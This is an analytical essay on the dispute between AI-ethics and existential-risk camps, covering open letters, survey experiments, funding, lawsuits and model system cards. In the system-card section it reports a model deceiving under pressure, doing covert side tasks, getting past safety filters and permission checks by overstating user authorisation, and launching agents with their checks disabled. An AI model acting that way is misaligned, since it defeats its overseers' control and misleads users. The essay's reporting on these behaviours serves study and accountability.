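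The letter's first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argued that ever-larger language models absorb prejudice from their training text, use a great deal of energy and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for understanding. Within days of the letter's publication, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accused its backers of spreading hype about "powerful digital minds" while ignoring people whom AI companies were already harming. They complained that the companies exploited workers and took data without permission, that synthetic media reproduced oppression and polluted public information, and that a few people were gaining too much power.

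They asked for regulation that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and the staff who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering models' output.

The two texts agree more than their tone suggests. Both support watermarks and holding companies accountable for harm, and both object to unelected technology leaders making the decisions. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Synthetic media was one of those harms, and they had just endorsed the letter's proposal for labelling it. But the letter contained no proposals to help exploited workers or artists. A pause on training bigger models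 would have left every existing system in use, so it would not have helped someone whom a hiring program had unfairly rejected.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who replied, also objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody had explained what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Reuters added that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

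In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

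The one-sentence statement did not call for any specific action, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training new models, as Altman and Hassabis did. This is probably why it attracted signatories that the pause letter had not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, on the need to address misinformation and malicious use as well, but the statement itself does not mention either.

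### Four positions on what comes first

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published in 2024, is the most developed case against existential-risk campaigns. TESCREAL covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that they inspire both the people racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and many of the people warning about it. On this view, the warnings help the builders, because if AGI is coming anyway and could kill everyone, the public should hope that a responsible company builds it first, and complaints about stolen artwork seem trivial by comparison.

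An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, so the paper's history is weaker than its argument about engineering. An engineer can test a bridge because someone has specified the load it must bear. Nobody can write such a specification for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build one is inherently unsafe, and they would have researchers build tools for defined purposes instead. Many people who signed the pause letter could accept this argument as it stands.

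It becomes the distraction argument because reporters, legislators and donors have limited time and money. The victims of today's systems are often poor or powerless, and they compete for attention with famous scientists who are talking about the end of the world. If the distant danger turns out to be imaginary, these victims will have lost out for nothing.

Those who put existential risk first usually start from scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a project lowers the probability of extinction by $\Delta p$, and $N$ people are alive, then

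$$\text{expected lives saved} = \Delta p \times N$$

With eight billion people alive, a project that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If it costs $100 million, that is $12,500 per life, which compares well with most government spending. Bostrom counts everyone who might live in the future as well, which makes the total far larger. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a society can repeal a bad law or compensate someone it has treated unfairly.

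But nobody can measure $\Delta p$. If the same $100 million lowers the probability by one in a billion, the cost rises to $12.5 million per life. A badly designed project could even make extinction more likely. So someone can accept the formula, agree that extinction would be far worse than discrimination, and still think that a bias audit is the better use of the next dollar. The argument from scale is a good reason for some people to work on preventing extinction full time, but it doesn't show that any particular appeal or research programme is worth its cost.

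Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks the two sides have mostly misunderstood each other. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) attributes the perceived conflict to the idea that both fields draw on one fixed pool of attention and resources. He argues that if they must have an opponent, it should be the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

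This fits the 2023 letters quite well. A regulator with the power to demand audits could use it against both a discriminatory hiring tool and a model that helps people make weapons. But some of the disagreements are about policy, and goodwill would not resolve them. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their model designs, whereas someone who worries about a terrorist or a hostile state copying a dangerous model would want those designs kept secret. A halt to frontier training would also at least give people working on either kind of harm more time, while repairing a biased model does little to keep a much more powerful one under control.

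Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of confrontation and bridging in research papers, challenges the division itself. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing power, from an accumulative one. In the second kind, many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't survive a shock that it once could have. In one example, fake videos destroy trust in the news, while surveillance and lost jobs destroy trust in the government. Attackers then use AI to shut down the electricity supply. The government knows what people should do, but too few people believe what it says, and the failures spread from one system to the next until recovery is impossible.

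If this is right, some work on misinformation, privacy and labour is existential-risk research, though few of the people doing it would call it that. The pause campaigners already knew of the idea, since their letter cites a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on present-day AI as an existential risk factor.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Societies have recovered from world wars and plagues, so Kasirzadeh needs to explain why this collapse would be permanent, and saying that the harms interact isn't quite enough. The argument is also little help in setting priorities, because nearly any harm could contribute to a general loss of resilience, and it is hard to say how much difference fixing one of them would make. Fairness researchers also take a risk if they accept it as the reason for their work, because racial discrimination in hiring would deserve attention even if it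 could never contribute to the end of the world.

### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about other harms?

The distraction argument combines three factual claims, each of which could be true or false independently: that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms, that they draw money away from work on those harms, and that they crowd out legislation. Researchers have tested only the first with experiments.

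Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some read about catastrophe, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits. They then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

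People who had just read headlines about AI catastrophe worried more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and lost jobs. This finding contradicts the distraction argument as a claim about individual readers. Whatever they had read, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

The main finding is that there was no distraction effect, but the experiments could have missed a small one. If Hoes and Gilardi divided their participants evenly, each experiment had roughly 1,000 people for each kind of headline. A comparison of that size will usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, or about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale of worry with a typical standard deviation of 2.5 points. A single experiment could miss a much smaller effect, though all three would be less likely to miss it. A large distraction effect is therefore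 unlikely, at least straight after people read a headline.

Critics who made the distraction argument in 2023 were also worried about months of coverage in which editors chose Hinton over a content moderator. An experiment that gives everyone headlines to read can't measure which headlines newspapers print, or whether people would sign a petition or change their vote. It also doesn't test the opposite effect, for example whether reading about bias changes people's views on extinction funding. Some existential-risk campaigners do complain that the smaller problems distract from the bigger one.

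In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring action. In October 2025, they tested which of 18 messages would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, using a sample of 1,063 people in the United States. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

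The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A message that people pick as most compelling about as often as least compelling scores about zero. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey, so the ranking of the messages should be fairly stable.

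Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

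These results don't clearly support either camp. Inequality, which is much closer to the concerns of AI ethics, also did badly, and the survey had no theme for biased algorithms. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than inequality. People may respond to dangers they can picture, whether or not those dangers are large. The survey also made people choose between messages. A message that loses to one about children can still persuade many people when they see it alone, so Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they call existential-risk messages ineffective. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

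Other evidence in the paper suggests that warnings about extinction never drew enough public attention to displace much else. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but they rank AI below war, unemployment and climate change.

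Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings of mortal danger moved them, among others, to act. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because this could create demand for laws that would also reduce the larger risks. Critics had accused existential-risk campaigners in 2023 of ignoring present harms, but two years later some of those campaigners were proposing to put such harms first in their campaigns. Parents who join a campaign about chatbots and children might reasonably want to know whether its organisers have other aims.

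### Money

The largest philanthropic funder of existential-risk work on AI is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In an overview of the field, Stephen McAleese estimated that it had granted about $336 million for AI safety by mid-2023, or roughly $40 million a year since its first grants in 2015. Its spending has grown since then, and in early 2025 it offered $40 million in a single call for technical research.

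Funders of rights and fairness work have also been spending more. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. In October 2025, a coalition called Humanity AI, which includes the MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years.

| Funder | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
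| Coefficient Giving | About $336 million in grants | 2015 to mid-2023 | Technical research, policy and training on risks from advanced AI |
| Ten foundations | More than $200 million promised | Announced November 2023 | Democracy, rights, workers, accountability |
| Humanity AI | $500 million promised | Five years from October 2025 | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security |

These figures do not show that rights work is now better funded, because the first row lists money that Coefficient Giving had already granted and the other two list pledges. Some foundations may also have relabelled grants they would have made anyway. Much of Humanity AI's money will go to schools, museums and unions rather than to work such as bias audits. Other donors also support both kinds of work.

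The figures make a simple version of the distraction argument hard to defend, because funding for rights work rose after the public started hearing about extinction. The two sides also probably weren't competing for the same money. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have otherwise given mostly to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. If they had never heard of superintelligence, they would more likely have given the money to buy malaria nets than to support the FAccT conference.

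Competition inside companies and universities is more plausible. A company has one budget for responsible AI, and a department that hires an alignment researcher might not hire a sociologist. Microsoft dismissed one of its ethics teams in March 2023, but this is poor evidence of distraction because it happened before the pause letter appeared and was part of much wider job cuts. Internal budgets would be better evidence, but companies don't publish them.

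### Legislation

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the letters to see which laws would have passed. The evidence consists of individual cases.

The UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is probably the best example in support of the distraction argument. The government built the agenda around the most capable models, and more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and rights groups, complained in an open letter that it had shut out the workers and communities AI affects most. Seats at a summit are limited, and if the discussion is about frontier models, the attendees will mostly be people who build or study them.

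American cases point the other way. President Biden's executive order, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with civil rights as well as biological weapons. In 2024, the year after the statement, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by automated systems, although legislators later postponed it, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic harm. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for years. Child-safety, civil-rights and existential-risk groups had all lobbied against the proposal because it threatened the laws each wanted.

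Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once believed the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong. He thinks that neither individual opinions nor the coalitions that influence policy have been affected as critics feared. In his view, the two communities have often benefited from each other's efforts since the Biden order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. A handful of cases can't prove this for legislation as a whole, but they suggest that the two communities compete in some settings, such as for places at a summit, and can help each other in others, such as when somebody proposes to abolish the rules.

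### The superintelligence statement and later coalitions

The Future of Life Institute changed its appeals after the pause letter. In October 2023, it and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, published a letter calling for three US policies to address both current harms and emerging threats.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak and Prince Harry signed the statement, as did the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. By the institute's count, it has 134,015 signatures, more than four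 times as many as the pause letter.

The superintelligence statement's requirement for public support partly answered the complaint that a few privileged people were deciding everyone's future. But the statement was further from the position of the 2023 critics than the pause letter had been. The pause letter called for watermarks and liability, which would apply to existing products. The superintelligence statement concerned only a system that nobody had yet built, so a company could comply with it and still sell discriminatory software.

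The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 warned against replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Gebru and colleagues had earlier accused the institute of neglecting three harms, including concentration of power. Their criticism may have influenced the declaration, or campaigners may have noticed that voters care about their jobs.

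### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (whose AI division makes the Grok models) in a San Francisco court. They sought the slowdown in AI development that the open letters had not achieved. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, an old consumer-rights group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

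Two of the four plaintiffs come from consumer protection and child safety, fields with long experience of suing large companies. But Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) has bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline, terms typical of security and catastrophic-risk specialists. None of the plaintiffs is a fairness research group or a civil-rights organisation, so the lawsuit is better evidence that existential-risk campaigners have found new allies than that they have reconciled with their old critics.

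Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The statute lets a private plaintiff take a practice that breaks some other law and challenge it as unfair competition. Here the other law is mainly public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the health of a community or interferes with its use of property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the property in question as including computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

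- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

To sue under this statute, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The four non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of the companies' models. A similar argument succeeded in 2023, when the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering a policy that threatened its mission. The defendants will presumably reply that the non-profits chose to work on AI, and that campaigning against a technology does not count as being injured by it.

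Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings, which the plaintiffs accept as true ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong"). It quotes Altman joking in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a securities filing from two days before the complaint, in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

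In 2023 Gebru and colleagues treated this kind of talk as hype that served the industry, but by 2026 it had become a legal liability. The quotations vary a lot in quality as evidence. Altman made his joke before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was making an estimate about the future of AI in general, not any one product. The securities filing is more awkward for Anthropic because companies write such documents carefully and can face penalties for misleading investors.

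According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want injunctions, or court orders, against the companies. One would bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of the complaint. Another would bar the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The companies could keep selling their existing systems and could presumably release smaller models. Unlike the pause letter, the request has no six-month limit.

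Mitchell's question about GPT-4 applies here too, because a court would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at mathematics but worse at writing, so the court would need a set of tests and someone to run them.

The remedy also does not match the most concrete harms in the complaint, which opens with incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. Those incidents would support an order to keep agents off other people's computers. An order freezing five companies' AI capabilities indefinitely depends much more on predictions, and a judge may well think that such a decision belongs to a legislature. The plaintiffs answer that legislatures have not acted and that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable.

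Other lawsuits combine present and future harms more directly. They allege harm to children and ask for limits on AI development that existential-risk researchers might also seek. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two sets of cases against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had given information to school shooters and advice on self-harm to children. In September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October over harm to users, including teenagers, and asked for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

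After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It did not attribute the pause to the lawsuit. Even so, the pause is closer to what the 2023 letter's signatories asked for than anything that happened that year.

A company that slows down can also get into legal trouble. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports a separate case in which the plaintiffs argue that the four developers broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and it has no obvious exception for preventing extinction. Unlike a voluntary pact, a court order or a statute would protect the companies from that charge.

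Meta declined to comment on the non-profits' lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. None of the companies had filed an answer in court by 13 November. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reported no ruling when it covered the case on 18 November.

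## What AI developers test and report when they release a model

Companies keep their safety budgets private, but they publish some of their safety work. When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a model card or system card. A model card describes how the developer trained a single model, what the model is for and how it did in tests. A system card also covers the other parts of the finished product, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Companies use the two names fairly loosely.

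The model card format comes from fairness research. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a short document with separate results for different groups of people, so that someone buying face-analysis software could see whether it made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. A frontier developer's card can now run to more than 200 pages, with only a few of them about bias.

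### Anthropic's card of September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers one model in two versions. Fable is for general use and blocks many requests about biology and hacking. Mythos has looser limits and is for vetted organisations.

Several kinds of specialist contribute to a card like this. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests. Its policy experts write scripts for conversations about subjects such as extremism, then read the transcripts. Paid crowd workers try to provoke bad answers. Outside testers include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Claude models grade some of the answers, and the alignment chapter includes a section with Claude's review of it.

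| Subject | Pages | Main kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (weapons, AI research by AI) | 31 | Human-run and automated tests, outside testing |
| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Misuse and users' wellbeing | 11 | Single requests, scripted conversations, expert review |
| Bias and elections | 7 | Paired political prompts, questions about social groups, election tests |
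| Agents | 13 | Malicious tasks, hidden instructions |
| Alignment | 49 | Simulated situations, monitoring of real use, study of the model's internals |
| Model welfare | 27 | Interviews with the model, tests of its preferences |
| Privacy | No section | |

Model welfare gets about nine times as many pages as demographic bias, which has roughly three of the seven pages in its row. Page counts are a crude measure, though, because charts take up a lot of room.

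Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are the bottleneck in developing new weapons. The tests included designing RNA sequences. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. The conclusion required judgement because no test score alone can show that a model has replaced an expert.

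Some of the security tests measure how well the model can carry out attacks, for example by having it look for exploitable flaws in the Firefox browser. Others measure how well it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to make an AI agent follow them instead of its user's. Anthropic reported that the model was its best so far at both.

The misuse tests start with single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Half of this testing checks that the model doesn't refuse harmless questions that merely sound alarming. For longer conversations, a policy expert specifies an imaginary user's persona, aim and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. Anthropic then reports how often the new model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation.

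In conversations about suicide and self-harm, it did this 60% of the time, give or take 14 percentage points, when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model). With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service, the figure was 94%. A business that builds its own chatbot on the model therefore starts much nearer to 60% unless it adds instructions or filters, which a general assurance that the model is "safe" would not have revealed.

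To test for political bias, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the prompts in each pair taking opposing sides. One might ask for an essay in favour of gun control and the other for an essay against it. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough. The new model scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for its predecessor. However, the grader could miss a bias that it shares with the model being tested.

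The demographic test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public set of multiple-choice questions that academics wrote in 2021. For example, a story might mention an old man and a young man in a phone shop, and the model has to choose which of them is bad with technology. If the story doesn't include that information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The test is an easy way to catch crude stereotypes but a poor guide to how a model would rank job applicants. Hiring experiments have found bias that appears only when the test resembles a real application.

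Information about privacy is scattered across the document and the company's website. Anthropic says its web crawler doesn't access password-protected pages, and the scripted conversations include requests to track or spy on people, which the new model handled worse than its predecessor. But the table of contents has no heading for whether the model repeats personal details from its training data, which is probably the first thing a privacy researcher would ask. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model's successor, the company by default keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring when people use Fable models.

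The alignment chapter is the longest, and some of its findings are unfavourable. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and unusually good at completing covert side tasks undetected. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic also found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In some other cases, the model launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. Together, these two behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored.

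In two sentences about the crowd workers, Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working practices. It does not say there how many people do the work, where they live or what they earn.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later and has a similar emphasis. It opens with the seven most important facts about the launch, which concern hacking ability, resistance to jailbreaks, alignment, two aspects of monitoring, safe behaviour by agents, and high-risk conversations. None is about bias or privacy. OpenAI says it filtered the training data "to reduce personal information" but doesn't report how much remained. It also revised the card on three dates in September, once to correct health-test results that came from a faulty set-up, so people may cite different numbers depending on which version they used.

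### Scores for 186 release reports

Two cards are too small a sample to show what the industry does. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected the reports that accompanied 186 model releases, plus 248 sources that appeared after release, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. They also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. They distinguished first-party evaluation, in which developers test their own models, from third-party evaluation by anyone else.

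They scored each report on seven kinds of social impact: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the developer reports nothing.
- 1: there is a vague mention, such as "we check for bias".
- 2: there is a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, but little about how the developer got it.
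- 3: there is enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

The scale measures only disclosure. A developer that fully described a test would get a 3 even if the test was bad or the model did terribly. Anthropic's two sentences about crowd workers would probably get a 1.

Companies averaged 0.76 for bias, 0.30 for privacy and 0.13 for moderation labour. Their highest average was 0.97, for sensitive content. The averages are low mostly because many reports don't cover the subject at all. Of the 186 reports, which include some from universities, governments and non-profits, 67% had nothing on bias, 83% had nothing on privacy and 92% had nothing on moderation labour. Anthropic's nine reports scored a total of one point for privacy.

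Third parties averaged 2.64 across all subjects, while developers averaged 0.77 (a figure that appears to include what they published after release). This comparison exaggerates the difference because a release report gets a 0 for every subject it omits, whereas a university paper on bias is scored only on bias. Counting only the subjects that each release report covered, developers averaged about 1.7. Third parties still gave more detail, but much of the gap comes from subjects that developers left out.

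Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias and the environment had declined. Combining their quarterly averages into years gives this picture:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Privacy | Environment | Moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

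Part of the fall could come from newcomers that never reported much, but established developers cut back too. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, then mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. However, the average for bias jumped to 1.09 in the last quarter of the data. Only eleven models came out in that quarter, so the jump may be noise.

### Did catastrophic-risk testing push out the rest?

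Developers' reporting on bias became less detailed in the same years that they began testing seriously for bioweapons knowledge and deception. This timing makes it tempting to argue that the newer concerns distracted them from bias.

The study can't show whether one caused the other. Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations that developers ran with the UK AI Safety Institute (a government testing body, since renamed), METR and Apollo Research, because the evaluations dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. None of the study's seven categories covers catastrophic risk. The data therefore show that reporting on bias fell, but not what, if anything, replaced it.

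Ilan Strauss and colleagues studied research papers rather than release reports in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, and found that the companies' research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while attention to bias had declined.

The paper is evidence that priorities changed, but only weak evidence that one subject pushed out the other. A company could lose interest in bias for political reasons and separately hire alignment researchers with new money. Alignment research also isn't the same as catastrophic-risk research, since it includes training a model to follow instructions, which makes a better product.

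Some of the scores do not fit well with the idea that catastrophic-risk testing displaces other work. Privacy reporting could hardly fall, since its average was already only 0.18 in 2022. Environmental reporting fell furthest, but it depends more on electricity records than on staff who could be testing for bioweapons. The developers best known for catastrophic-risk testing also scored above the industry average of 0.76 for bias: Google averaged 2.0, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22. Elon Musk's xAI scored zero in all seven categories. Large companies have more staff for everything, so Google might have reported even more on bias if it had never tested for weapons, but the companies that neglect bias are mostly not the ones focused on catastrophic risk.

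Saturated benchmarks are another possible explanation. A test is saturated when every new model gets nearly full marks, which leaves little reason to keep running it. OpenAI has retired several safety tests for this reason, but it replaced some of them with harder ones based on real conversations. Saturation therefore explains why a company drops an old bias test, but not why it doesn't find a better one. It also doesn't explain the lack of reporting on energy use, which isn't a test with a top score.

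The interviews point mainly to commercial incentives. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee explained that business customers worry about toxic output because it embarrasses them, while bias and unequal performance threaten their reputation less. This matches the scores, where sensitive content ranked first. Interviewees also mentioned a shortage of staff and of good tests for most social impacts. The staff shortage is compatible with catastrophic-risk work displacing work on social impacts, but nobody quoted in the main findings blamed catastrophic-risk work. Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of these reasons is.

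Politics probably matters too. The employee who described the incentives also said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies had to deal with the Trump administration's new purchasing rules and that complaints of political "bias" could become high-profile business risks. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes political even-handedness as "the lens" through which the company trains and evaluates Claude for bias. On Anthropic's own test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, close to Google's and xAI's models and well above Meta's Llama 4, at 66%.

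Anthropic's cards still cover demographic bias. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists the same three tests of politics, demographics and elections as the September card. But a developer can now spend more effort on "bias" without giving more attention to the people fairness researchers worried about in 2019. If anything has displaced demographic bias in these documents, it could as easily be political bias as bioweapons.

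Legal exposure also favours reporting on catastrophic risk over reporting on bias. A published test showing that a model favours white applicants could be used as evidence in a discrimination suit, so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing it. For catastrophic risk, the law increasingly rewards disclosure. Anthropic says it uses its compliance framework to meet California's law on frontier models and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it brings in outside testers under that framework. California's law took effect only in January 2026, well after the averages for bias had dropped, so it can't have caused the decline, though it could easily help the gap persist.

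### What outsiders can check

Some gaps in a developer's report matter less because anyone with access to the model can fill them. A researcher can send it a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, or ask the same medical question in English and Hindi. Reuel and colleagues found 465 third-party results on bias and 1,388 on sensitive content. They found none on moderation labour, and testing a model does not show how much the people who labelled its training data earned.

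Environmental costs are nearly as hard. The carbon emissions from training are roughly

$$\text{chips} \times \text{hours} \times \text{power per chip} \times \text{carbon per unit of electricity}$$

If 10,000 chips run for 90 days at one kilowatt each, including cooling, they use 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. Generating that electricity emits about 650 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that runs mainly on hydropower, at about 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 13,000 tonnes on a coal-heavy grid, at 600 grams. An outsider usually doesn't know how many chips the developer used, for how long or where. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't give the zip code of their data centres, so even developers may not know the location.

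Outsiders can test some privacy risks but not others. Security researchers showed in 2021 that they could get a language model to output names and phone numbers from its training data, and anyone can try the same attack on a newer model. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the model won't reveal personal data, because a different prompt might have worked. Only the developer can look up what personal data went into training, or say who reads users' conversations and when it deletes them.

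Catastrophic-risk testing is divided in the same way. Outsiders can attack a released model's safeguards, but they need the developer's permission to test a version without them. Testing such a version is the best way to find out what the model could do if misused, and Anthropic gives some external evaluators access to one. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its figure for misbehaviour in internal use unless the company shares its records.

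Reuel and colleagues propose standard templates for reports, legal protection for developers that disclose problems in good faith, and public systems for reporting energy use securely. Templates would make omissions easier to notice, but they might also encourage companies to report whichever test is easiest to run. Small developers would find the paperwork hardest. Outsiders are also least likely to check these developers' models, because third-party researchers mostly study popular American and Chinese ones.

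## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer lets them, and developers find it harder to refuse a government than a university. The UK established the first state body for this work, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit. It had previously been called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The change caused an argument because ministers also announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

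### The remit of 2023

In the launch announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four subjects for early tests:

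- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation campaigns
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy
- the safety and security of the system, such as whether its safeguards survive an attack
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene

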